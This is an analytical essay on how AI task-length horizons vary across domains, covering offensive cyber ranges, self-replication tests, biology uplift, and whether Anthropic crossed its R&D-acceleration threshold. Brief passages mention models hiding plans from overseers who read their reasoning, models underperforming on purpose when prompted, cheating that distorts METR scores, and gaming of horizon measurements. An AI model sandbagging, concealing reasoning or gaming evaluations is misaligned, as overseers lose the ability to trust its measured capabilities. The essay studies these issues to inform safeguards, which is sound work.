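METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) tested the conditions on nine existing benchmarks, chosen because they had public scores for many models and some estimate of how long the tasks take people. METR fitted its logistic formula to the published scores, correcting for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions, and ran almost no new experiments. Where a benchmark reported only an overall score, METR assumed that success fell with task length as quickly as on METR's own suite.

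| Domain | Benchmarks | 50% horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, maths contests, science questions | METR's suite, LiveCodeBench, MATH, Mock AIME, GPQA | 50 to over 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen or browser | OSWorld, WebArena | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Driving | Tesla's driver-assistance software | Not comparable | About 20 months |
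| Questions about videos | Video-MME, CG-Bench | None | None |

Growth was exponential or slightly faster in every domain where METR could fit a trend. In computer use, agents could complete tasks only about one-fiftieth as long as those in the main trend, which put them roughly two years behind. That ratio may not be stable, though. OSWorld found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of the failures it sampled, and a developer who fixed that weakness could close much of the gap quickly. A dangerous ability held back by a single missing skill could catch up in the same way, without following any trend.

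Driving does not meet the condition on pace. Over two years, a horizon that doubles every four months grows 64-fold, while one that doubles every 20 months, as the driving horizon does, grows about 2.3-fold. METR based the driving figure on user-reported distances between driver takeovers in Teslas, and noted that Waymo was probably far ahead of Tesla.

Video question answering fails the first condition. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that gentle decline gives a 50% horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, which isn't very meaningful. METR suspects that questions about long videos take about as many steps as questions about short ones. It also found that OpenAI's o1 did no worse on freelance programming jobs that paid more. METR leaves out a benchmark if, for most models, doubling a task's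 length raises the odds of failure by less than 28%. The average rise on METR's own suite is about 80%.

Ordinary office work may also fall below that cut-off. *Import AI 452* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, describes an MIT study in which workers judged AI output on 3,000 text-based tasks from their own jobs. In mid-2024 the best models succeeded 50% of the time on tasks of three to four hours, and 70% of the time on tasks of one minute. The 70% horizon was therefore about 200 times shorter than the 50% horizon, whereas on METR's curve with a slope of 1 it is a little under half as long. This implies that doubling a task's length raised the odds of failure by only about 12%. Clark presents the study as support for METR's trend, and it does show rapid progress, but length predicts difficulty so weakly on these tasks that a small improvement in skill moves the horizon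 by days.

The same models can also improve at very different speeds depending on how they work. *Think Fast* (2026) measured horizons for answers that models give without writing out any reasoning, and found doubling times of 246 to 387 days across task categories. The estimates are noisy but much longer than recent doubling times for agents. This matters for safety because overseers often read a model's written reasoning, so a model hiding a plan from them has to make it without writing it down.

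METR warns that its comparison is rough. Several benchmarks had no measured human times, so Kwa timed himself on 28 maths problems, of which he solved 24, and took programming times from his own practice for job interviews. The comparison may also leave out domains where progress is slow, because people tend to build benchmarks where they expect progress soon and developers can train on tasks that are easy to score. METR listed benchmarks for software vulnerabilities and laboratory protocols as future work. The comparison therefore makes an exponential trend in a dangerous domain plausible, but it doesn't supply r or dₓ for any such domain.

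### Independent estimates of cyber horizons

Peters (2025), in *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, applied METR's method to five cyber benchmarks in July 2025. The doubling time was about five months, close to METR's, but the best models had a 50% horizon of only six minutes. OpenAI's o3 had a software horizon of 110 minutes at about that time, so r, the ratio of the software horizon to the cyber horizon, was around 18, or about four doublings.

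Peters called the work a rough research note. In *extending cyber task horizons* (2025), he listed its weaknesses: he had relied heavily on AI to estimate the human times, each agent had one attempt at each task, and all the longer tasks came from capture-the-flag competitions, in which players solve security puzzles to find hidden text.

Lyptus Research, an AI safety organisation, published a larger study in 2026, with 291 tasks and ten security professionals to calibrate the human times. According to Clark, it found a doubling time of 9.8 months for models since 2019 and 5.7 months for those since 2024. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 3.2 hours and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex had one of 3.1 hours, both longer than the fitted trends predicted. METR's software horizon for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, so r had fallen to about 4.

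Much of that remaining gap may come from the computing budget. Lyptus limited each attempt to two million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that with ten million tokens, the horizon of GPT-5.3-Codex rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. The larger budget alone added 1.8 doublings, or ten months of progress at the study's own pace. METR gives agents enough computing power for their results to level off, so comparing its horizons with budget-limited ones exaggerates r.

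### The UK AI Security Institute's estimates

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has its own suite of self-contained cyber tasks, in which an agent must find and exploit a weakness in a target system. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. AISI focuses on the 80% horizon and limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. Under that limit, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

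In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* described a figure of about that size as an upper bound. In February 2026, it estimated 4.7 months for models since late 2024. Leaving out any single model gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The table shows how long 3.8 doublings, the increase from a 12-hour to a one-month horizon, would take at each published pace.

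| Estimate | Models | Success rate | Doubling time | Time for 3.8 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, July 2025 | Five years to mid-2025 | 50% | About 5 months | 19 months |
| AISI, November 2025 | Not given | 50% and 80% | 8 months | 30 months |
| Lyptus, 2026 | Since 2019 | 50% | 9.8 months | 37 months |
| Lyptus, 2026 | Since 2024 | 50% | 5.7 months | 22 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | Since late 2024 | 80% | 4.7 months | 18 months |
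| METR's software data, as AISI read them | Since late 2024 | 80% | 4.2 months | 16 months |

The recent cyber estimates are close to the software pace, and AISI's lowest estimate when one model is left out is slightly faster. On this evidence, cyber ability has roughly kept up with software ability since 2024.

Then Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did far better than either of AISI's trends predicted. At 4.7 months per doubling, task length should take about 23 months to grow from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes to eight hours. By May 2026, eight months after Sonnet 4.5, Mythos Preview was completing all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of the six, and on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit.

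Six tasks are too few to estimate a horizon. A model with an 80% chance at each would complete all six about a quarter of the time, so the result is consistent with an 80% horizon of eight hours or a much longer one. The longest task in the suite takes 12 hours, and AISI says that without the token limit, success rates are so high that it can't calculate a horizon. AISI could not tell whether the two models represented a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. Models had reached the ceiling of the cyber tests at about the same time as that of METR's software tests.

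### Simulated networks

AISI also uses cyber ranges, simulated computer networks in which an agent must carry out a whole attack. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two ranges, one requiring a 32-step attack on a company network and the other a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Performance kept rising as agents were given more computing power, with no sign of a plateau. An evaluator therefore can't give a single figure for r without also stating the compute budget.

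The company network, The Last Ones, has no defenders, and the agent starts with access to it. In the May results, Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete the industrial range, which it did in three of ten attempts. AISI had tested an earlier version of Mythos Preview, and the improvement came from a newer one. A warning system that measures each model only once, at release, would have missed this improvement.

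AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a harder range with stronger security and no deliberately planted attack route. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two models had solved it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

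Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Those hours are the agent's running time, not a time horizon.

The jump from no successes to success on every attempt is much steeper than we would expect from a horizon trend. On METR's curve with a slope of 1, raising the success rate on a task from 10% to 90% requires a horizon 81 times as long. That is 6.3 doublings, which would take nearly two years at 3.6 months each. But OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about three months after METR published its horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol.

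The trend in task length describes an average over many tasks, but a cyber range is a single task, on which an agent's runs usually all succeed or all fail. Success at a particular operation therefore tends to go from rare to reliable between one model and the next, and a smooth trend can't predict when that will happen for the operation a hospital or ministry is worried about. Partial progress might give earlier warning, and AISI records how many of the 32 steps in The Last Ones each model completes.

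Other evaluators had found the same weakness in long operations shortly before it disappeared. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* reported that GPT-5.3-Codex did well on single tasks but completed none of the company's longer attack scenarios. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* still found clear limitations against hardened targets and a decline on tasks requiring long stretches of coherent work, which agrees with AISI's range results for that model. A developer that had treated this weakness as a lasting reason to discount single-task horizons would have been wrong within months.

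Success on Zero Energy is some way from success against a defended organisation. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no human team was watching the network. The simulated company was small and had no cloud services or real users. A setup error also placed the models further inside the network than AISI intended, though they had no login credentials. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the results don't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

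Other considerations suggest that the results understate the danger. Haigh noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" (quoted in The Jakarta Post, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026) because the models had done original security research of a kind it had not seen before. AISI has also seen no evidence that the acceleration since April will slow.

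For cyberattacks by outsiders, models that anyone can download cross the threshold some time after the leading models do, and safeguards on a company's own service don't protect against them. Lyptus put the delay at 5.7 months. AISI found that GLM-5.2, a downloadable model, matched the best models of four months earlier on AISI's single tasks. This delay is the time a regulator would have to get defenders ready.

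### Self-replication

According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the success rate on AISI's tests of simplified pieces of self-replication rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. These success rates can be roughly converted into horizon growth. On METR's curve with a slope of 1, the odds of success on a fixed set of tasks grow in proportion to the horizon. Going from 5% to 60% multiplies the odds by about 28, which is 4.8 doublings of the horizon in two years, or one every five months.

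For comparison, the same report found that the success rate on ordinary software tasks that take people at least an hour rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40% by mid-2025. The same conversion again gives about one doubling every five months. Both results depend on rounded percentages and an assumed slope, but they suggest that AI has improved at the tasks involved in self-replication about as fast as at software tasks in general, as one would expect, since most of those tasks are software work.

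The test doesn't provide the ratio r, because it has no task that covers the whole operation. AISI thought a real attempt was unlikely to succeed, since a model would have to complete several such actions in sequence without anyone noticing. A model that succeeded 60% of the time at each stage of a five-stage operation would complete all five only 8% of the time. Avoiding detection adds a difficulty that task length doesn't measure, since renting a server takes a person the same few minutes whether or not a fraud team is checking the account.

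AISI found no evidence of a model trying to replicate on its own initiative. This finding is about models' inclinations, which a trend in capability does not measure. AISI did find that models can sometimes deliberately underperform when prompted to.

### Biology

RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes hard security puzzles that novices mostly failed in an experiment, even with eight hours and a chatbot from August 2025. People with no security training can now solve all of them by having an agent do the whole job. In cybersecurity, a measure of what agents do alone therefore also covers much of what they do for novices.

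Biology is different because someone has to do the laboratory work by hand. Developers worry mainly about how much a model helps a person, which researchers call uplift. People with PhDs scored 38% on AISI's open-ended biology questions, and the best models now score up to 60% higher. AISI also found that models can write a detailed laboratory protocol in seconds, a task that takes an expert several hours.

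A model that writes a laboratory protocol would succeed at a task of several hours if the work were scored like one of METR's tasks. But that success is little evidence that the person using the protocol can carry it out. Laboratory work also takes a long time for reasons unrelated to difficulty, such as waiting days for cells to grow, so a week-long experiment may involve only a few hours of decisions.

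Uplift studies compare groups of people instead. In one by AISI, non-experts who used leading models had 4.7 times higher odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus than people who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* describes this as making success almost five times more likely, but an odds ratio is not a ratio of probabilities. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean that 34% of the AI group did, which is 3.4 times the share. If half of the internet group had succeeded, 82% of the AI group would have.

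Writing a protocol is the part of the work that best suits a text model. A randomised trial published in 2026 tested whether models help with the hands-on part, by having 153 novices attempt a series of laboratory tasks with either mid-2025 models or the internet alone. The AI group was no more likely to complete the whole series. It did better on most of the individual tasks, but the differences could have been due to chance, and so few people in either group finished the series that the trial could have missed a real benefit. Transformer also reports internal AISI studies in which novices succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, so the evidence is mixed.

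None of these results can be placed on METR's chart. A longer software horizon might help a model with the computer-based parts of biology, such as designing DNA constructs. AISI found that agents could retrieve the right sequences for this task but struggled to finish a design. However, there is no known way to convert a software horizon into a person's success at a laboratory bench. A developer with a biology threshold needs trials with people, and it should not be reassured by a short software horizon, because a chatbot that can't work alone for ten minutes may still give good advice.

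### What to do with a software date in each domain

For single cyber tasks, all three conditions roughly hold, and the formula gives usable dates. If the cyber horizon doubles every 5.7 months from the 3.2 hours that Lyptus measured for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it will reach 167 hours in October 2028. If it starts from the 10.5 hours that GPT-5.3-Codex reached with the larger budget, it will get there around the end of 2027. The software trend, with a doubling time of 131 days, gave June 2027. By these estimates, a developer that used the software date for cyber would have prepared six to 16 months early, which is a tolerable error for a safeguard.

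The date predicted from the software trend may be too late for complete attacks. AISI's prediction about Zero Energy proved wrong within the year, even though AISI tracks cyber ability closely and built the range with the security centre's advice. Since each range is only one task, a developer should test each major version of its model on several ranges and treat any success as a reason to act, whatever date the trend gives.

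The software trend gives a plausible rate of improvement for self-replication but no starting point. Developers could use that rate to decide how often to repeat their tests. If task length doubles every five months, the success rate on a fixed set of tasks would rise from 5% to about 22% in a year, so an annual test would miss most of the warning. Predicting when models will cross the threshold would also require a test of the whole self-replication process and an estimate of how long it would take people.

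## Combining the errors and checking past warnings

Each correction so far moves the crossing date by a different number of months, and a developer has to decide how many to apply together. Experience since 2025 helps, because forecasters have projected the trend several times and Anthropic has declared that it crossed an autonomy threshold.

### One table for a 167-hour trigger

The table starts from Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon in February 2026 and assumes that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the pace the press reported for METR's newest suite. With a 50% success rate, contractor time and ordinary test tasks, the trend crosses 167 hours in late March 2027. Each row changes one of those assumptions. Changing the horizon or the threshold by a factor of k moves the date by 3.6 × log₂(k) months.

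| Change | Factor | Doublings | Shift | Crossing date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | None | March 2027 |
| 80% success instead of 50% | 5 | 2.3 | 8 months later | December 2027 |
| METR's testers were unusually fast or slow as a group | 2.3 | 1.2 | 4 months earlier or later | November 2026 to August 2027 |
| Expert time instead of contractor time | 5 to 18 | 2.3 to 4.2 | 8 to 15 months later | December 2027 to June 2028 |
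| A company's own research work instead of test tasks | 33 to 41 | 5.0 to 5.4 | 18 to 19 months later | Autumn 2028 |

Adding the largest delay from every row would put the date in early 2031, which is far too late because the rows overlap. The 33-fold and 41-fold gaps probably already include much of the difference between experts and contractors. If that difference is tenfold, the rest of the last row adds only about six to seven months.

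The rows for testers and for experts also overlap, because both depend on how fast METR's contractors worked. If the contractors were unusually slow, part of the measured gap between them and maintainers would disappear with a more typical group.

The shifts for success rate and internal work can be added, because Naam compared 80% horizons with 80% horizons. A trigger of 167 hours of internal research at 80% success needs both shifts, about 27 months in total, which puts it in mid-2029. Naam's factor is probably too large for internal work at 50% success. OpenAI's October figures imply a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours on its own tasks, while press reports put GPT-6 Astra's at about 40 hours on METR's tasks. That gap is 18-fold and implies a delay of 15 months.

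Independent errors that could go either way also combine to less than their sum. The tester row is 1.2 doublings, and METR's usual factor-of-two error for a single model is 1 doubling. Together they come to √(1.2² + 1²), or about 1.6 doublings, which is under six months instead of the eight months from adding them directly.

The three rows that only delay the date carry the main risk of a missed warning, because a developer that wrongly applies one gets its warning 8 to 19 months late. Each suits some harms: a high success rate for sabotage that must never fail, expert time for replacing a company's own staff, and the internal-work row for automating its research. None suits an attacker who can easily retry. At one success in ten attempts, the fitted curve had already reached about 167 hours in February 2026.

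The tester row could move the date either way, but the known bias would make it earlier. Counting the attempts that people abandoned lengthened the horizons by 28 to 47%, which brings the date forward by one to two months. A cautious developer would therefore keep the 50% rate, contractor time and test tasks, subtract the four months for tester error, and plan for November 2026.

### How earlier projections turned out

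In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues expected a one-month horizon between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025), which covered the first version of the paper, gave a slightly narrower range of late 2028 to early 2031. Infobae also repeated a report in *Nature* that horizons had doubled every three months during 2024. The table projects both paces from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes in February 2025.

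| Date | At 207 days per doubling | At three months per doubling | Estimate for the best public model |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 3.1 hours | 14 hours | 12 hours (5.3 to 66) |
| May 2026 | 4.3 hours | 27 hours | At least 16 hours (8.5 to 55) |
| September 2026 | 6.3 hours | 67 hours | About 40 hours, as the press reported in November |

The long-run pace was too slow by a factor of about four in February and six in September. At that pace, a 40-hour horizon would not have arrived until March 2028, 18 months after GPT-6 Astra came out. The three-month pace was much closer, though it overshot in September. A forecaster in 2025 could have chosen either, and the one based on the longer record looked safer.

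Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* shows how the slower line reassured people. The article reasonably argued that METR's study did not predict AI able to replace most workers within five years, and that the study was, if anything, evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. That argument depended on the seven-month pace, which did not continue.

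METR's own six-month projection looks better. In November 2025, when GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes, METR judged that OpenAI's models would stay below 20 hours until about May 2026 if the trend held. To pass 20 hours by then, the horizon would have had to double every 63 days, faster than any trend METR has fitted to its suites. Doubling every 89 days would have brought it to 11 hours, and doubling every 207 days to five hours.

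The projection probably held. The OpenAI models that METR measured in those six months were well below 20 hours, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex both had horizons of roughly six hours. But METR published no horizon for GPT-5.5, the strongest OpenAI model of that spring, so the projection can't be fully checked. A month after the period ended, GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was 11 hours or more than 270, depending on how METR counted cheating.

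Cotra's forecast had a range, so it is easier to score. On 14 January 2026, when the best model had a horizon of about five hours, she gave a median of 24 hours for the longest horizon at the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would be below about 15 hours and a one-in-five chance that it would be above about 40. By May, Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was put at "at least 16 hours". In September, the reported figure for GPT-6 Astra was at the top of her range, with nearly four months of the year left.

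She had abandoned the forecast long before that. She explained in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that she wasn't relying only on the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6. METR's suite had 19 software tasks that it estimated would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably. She then guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of 2026, if anyone could still measure it. A horizon of 40 hours in early September that doubled every 3.6 months would reach about 85 hours by the end of December, so her second guess may prove slightly high.

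These forecasts missed mostly because the pace changed. METR's six-month projection was less exposed to such a change because it covered a short period and allowed for nearly three doublings, while the recent trend predicted about two at most. By contrast, a one-month trigger in 2025 was more than seven doublings away.

### Did Anthropic cross its threshold?

Even a correct forecast of the time horizon is a useful warning only if the horizon tracks the autonomy threshold. The best test so far is Anthropic's threshold for accelerating its own research, defined as making two years of progress in one year, because an outside group has checked it.

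The first review came in May 2026. Anthropic had argued in its February risk report that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, relying partly on a survey of how staff used the model. METR (2026) found the evidence inadequate because the survey was small, its questions were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed research up a great deal before automating all of it. It still agreed with the conclusion, because its own evaluations of the model and the lack of public reports of automated research supported it. It asked Anthropic for more leading indicators, measures that would move before the threshold was crossed.

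Kwa (2026) worked through one such measure in July. Anthropic's staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If each line was as good and as concise as before, standard economic models implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's total output. Others at METR disagreed with the assumptions. Even if the assumptions were right, doubling researchers' output doesn't necessarily double the speed at which a company improves its models, because experiments also have to wait for computing power.

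Anthropic's August report put the speed-up below the threshold. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company was less confident of this than before, because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared the public wording with the private version that METR read. Publicly, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Privately, its central estimate was just below two and more likely too high than too low, but it considered an overall speed-up above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

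Describing 1.97 as "less than two" was correct, but it gave readers little idea of how close the figure was to two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published with that review on 5 November, estimated that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled (1.3 to 3 times), mostly because of AI. Brinsa notes that the team was not unanimous.

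According to thezvi, METR's data included:

- benchmark scores for internal models, combined into Anthropic's capability index
- figures on the efficiency of algorithms and on computing power
- headcount, and which staff were responsible for which advances
- counts of merged code and spending on running agents
- staff surveys and about 15 interviews

The list does not include time horizons. It is only a summary, and the detailed version, which Anthropic redacted, may include one. But METR could not have measured a horizon for the newest models itself, because Brinsa reports that METR neither requested nor received access to run them. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three of these models between July and October.

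Only timing links task length to the speed-up, and only loosely. Rodriguez points out that the speed-up seems to begin around October 2025, when Claude had become able to write code on its own for hours at a time. METR thinks other causes also played a large part in late 2025, so the timing doesn't show that longer task lengths produced the speed-up.

The public evidence for the doubling is mostly the capability index, and METR's interval for its 1.9-fold speed-up (1.5 to 2.8) includes only the uncertainty in each model's score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR varied its analysis. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included every developer's models. METR offered two explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks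 than its rivals' models.

Rodriguez reports that Ord reached 1.4 by a different argument. Ord argues that Claude Mythos Preview came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump, and that this jump makes the later trend look too steep. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* made a similar point when the model appeared, suggesting that the pace could fall back as computing power returned to its trend. At 1.4, two years of progress takes about 17 months, and Anthropic would not have crossed its threshold.

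Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the test scores were the part of the evidence Anthropic had left unredacted, not METR's main reason. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously, but outsiders can't check that. Rodriguez also cites the economist Karthik Tadepalli, who tested the result against public data expecting to weaken it and ended up convinced.

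The public numbers alone put the index close to the threshold, at 1.9, just under two, with an interval that included values on both sides. Cotra judged the threshold crossed, and on 10 November Anthropic declared the same in a filing for its stock market listing. Anthropic's declaration is stronger evidence than the index, since the company had the private data and the declaration brings its own safeguards into force. But the filing relied partly on models Anthropic expected to build, so the exact date of crossing is unknown.

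Most forecasters were surprised. thezvi writes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up.

### When a horizon trigger would have gone off

The test case also lets us compare possible triggers. The table shows when the best public model reached each one, or would reach it if task length doubled every 3.6 months from Opus 4.6. It compares those dates with 15 July 2026, the date of the models that METR thought might already have crossed the threshold, and with Anthropic's declaration on 10 November.

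| Trigger horizon | Date reached | Compared with 15 July | Compared with 10 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | August 2025 | 11 months before | 15 months before |
| 8 hours | February 2026 | 5 months before | 9 months before |
| 20 hours | Late April 2026 (projected) | Under 3 months before | 6 months before |
| 167 hours | March 2027 (projected) | 8 months after | Almost 5 months after |
| 2,000 hours | April 2028 (projected) | 21 months after | 17 months after |

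A one-month trigger would have gone off too late, as would every version of it in the first table that requires more reliability, expert hours or real research work. The internal-work row seemed the best match for a research threshold, but it gives a date of autumn 2028, about two years after the declaration.

The likely reason is that the trigger and the threshold concern different things. A horizon measures what an agent finishes alone. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting them, and Bot Mutiny reports that METR found AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. A researcher who checks each result can work much faster with an agent even if it fails at half of its day-long tasks.

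Only the short triggers would have given real notice. Anthropic's abandoned two-to-eight-hour checkpoint, measured in METR's hours, would have given five to 15 months. One company's experience can't establish a general conversion from hours to research speed, and in 2024 Anthropic had sensible reasons for thinking eight hours was too low a bar for stronger safeguards. But a twofold research speed-up was under way at a horizon of roughly 20 hours, which METR had considered too short for a tenfold one.

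### The case for acting on the trend

Those who favour tying safeguards to the trend can point out that Kwa and colleagues' long-run pace, Cotra's January median, Greenblatt's estimate and AISI's expectation that no 2026 model would solve its Zero Energy range all underestimated progress. Forecasts based on the trend had smaller errors than most judgements made without it, provided they used the recent pace. A developer that had begun to prepare at a task length of 20 hours would have been months early, which costs money, but one that waited for proof would have had no time left.

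Suppose that adding safeguards too late is nine times as bad as adding them unnecessarily. A developer should then act as soon as the chance of crossing the threshold reaches 10%, which happens well before the central date of any projection.

Outsiders can also check a time horizon by refitting the curve to METR's published runs. An investigation inside a company depends on that company's cooperation, and Anthropic could redact any non-public information without METR's agreement. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, and that METR acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect METR's future access. In a post on X that ETV Bharat reproduced, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check.

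### The case against

Opponents can accept the whole record and still object that it supports preparation more than a gate. A gate stops a release or a training run, so it needs a reading that both sides accept. METR's readings for GPT-5.6 Sol put it either far below a one-month trigger or far past it, depending on the scoring rule used. The Anthropic case also weakens the link between horizons and danger, because METR assessed the speed-up without visibly using horizons.

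A gate would also give developers a reason to keep the score low rather than high. *How to game the METR plot* found that METR's original suite had only six samples between two and four hours, mostly from cybersecurity contests, and that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved none of them. A developer could lengthen its model's horizon by training on such contests, or keep it short by neglecting that narrow skill. METR has since added many long tasks, which makes this harder, but the highest readings still depend on few tasks.

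The most basic objection is that long horizons may become uninformative. Cotra observes in Planned Obsolescence that people can hardly split a one-hour debugging job but routinely divide a month-long project among several colleagues. If agents can also divide work, those that reliably complete 80-hour tasks could make steady progress on projects of any size. Their horizon, measured by how long one person working alone would need, would then rise sharply, and a model might pass 167 hours and 2,000 hours at almost the same time. Her colleague Tom has proposed measuring difficulty by how long a large team would need.

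She doubts that this would work completely, because dividing a six-month project cleanly might itself be a two-month task. But the possibility is a stronger argument against long triggers than against short ones. Opponents of any gate and supporters of an early one can therefore agree that nobody should wait for a 167-hour trigger.

### What a rule should state in advance

The disputes over GPT-5.6 Sol and over 1.97 arose because nobody had settled certain questions before the results came in. A regulator or developer that ties safeguards to the trend should settle at least these:

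- The unit. The rule needs a named task suite, a success rate, and either contractor or expert time. For an 80% rate it also needs to define whether that means the average over all tasks or a typical task.
- The models. A rule about AI research has to cover models that the company uses but hasn't released. METR dated these from the day most of Anthropic's staff could use them, which a regulator could copy.
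- The measurement. The evaluator should fix the scaffold, the computing budget and the treatment of cheating before the test. If the developer has to show that its model is safe, the highest defensible reading should count.
- The margin. An estimate of 1.97 against a threshold of two needs a rule about whether the central figure or the top of the range decides.
- The default. If the horizon is beyond what the suite can measure, the developer should treat the trigger as crossed until it has better evidence.
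- A second indicator. For AI research this could be the share of research that agents lead, or a survey with a precise question. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked Anthropic what its staff survey had actually asked and how long people had spent answering.

The rule should also include the time that safeguards take to build, because that sets when work must start:

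H_start = H* ÷ 2^(T/d)

- H_start is the horizon at which the developer begins.
- H* is the trigger horizon.
- T is the time needed to build the safeguards.
- d is the doubling time.

If the trigger is 167 hours, the work takes six months and task length doubles every 3.6 months, the developer must start when task length reaches about 53 hours. If the work takes a year, the developer must start at about 17 hours, close to the point where METR's TH1.1 readings became unreliable. With a 20-hour trigger and a year of work, the starting point is two hours.

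Finally, the rule needs a consequence that the developer can't rewrite once a model has crossed the threshold. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi expects that when a model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the company will change the threshold or find a way to ignore the crossing. thezvi argues that the company should honour the threshold anyway. Anthropic's declaration will test this. Its policy calls for security strong enough to stop the best-resourced hackers, but Rodriguez reports that the filing committed the company only to evaluating the implications.
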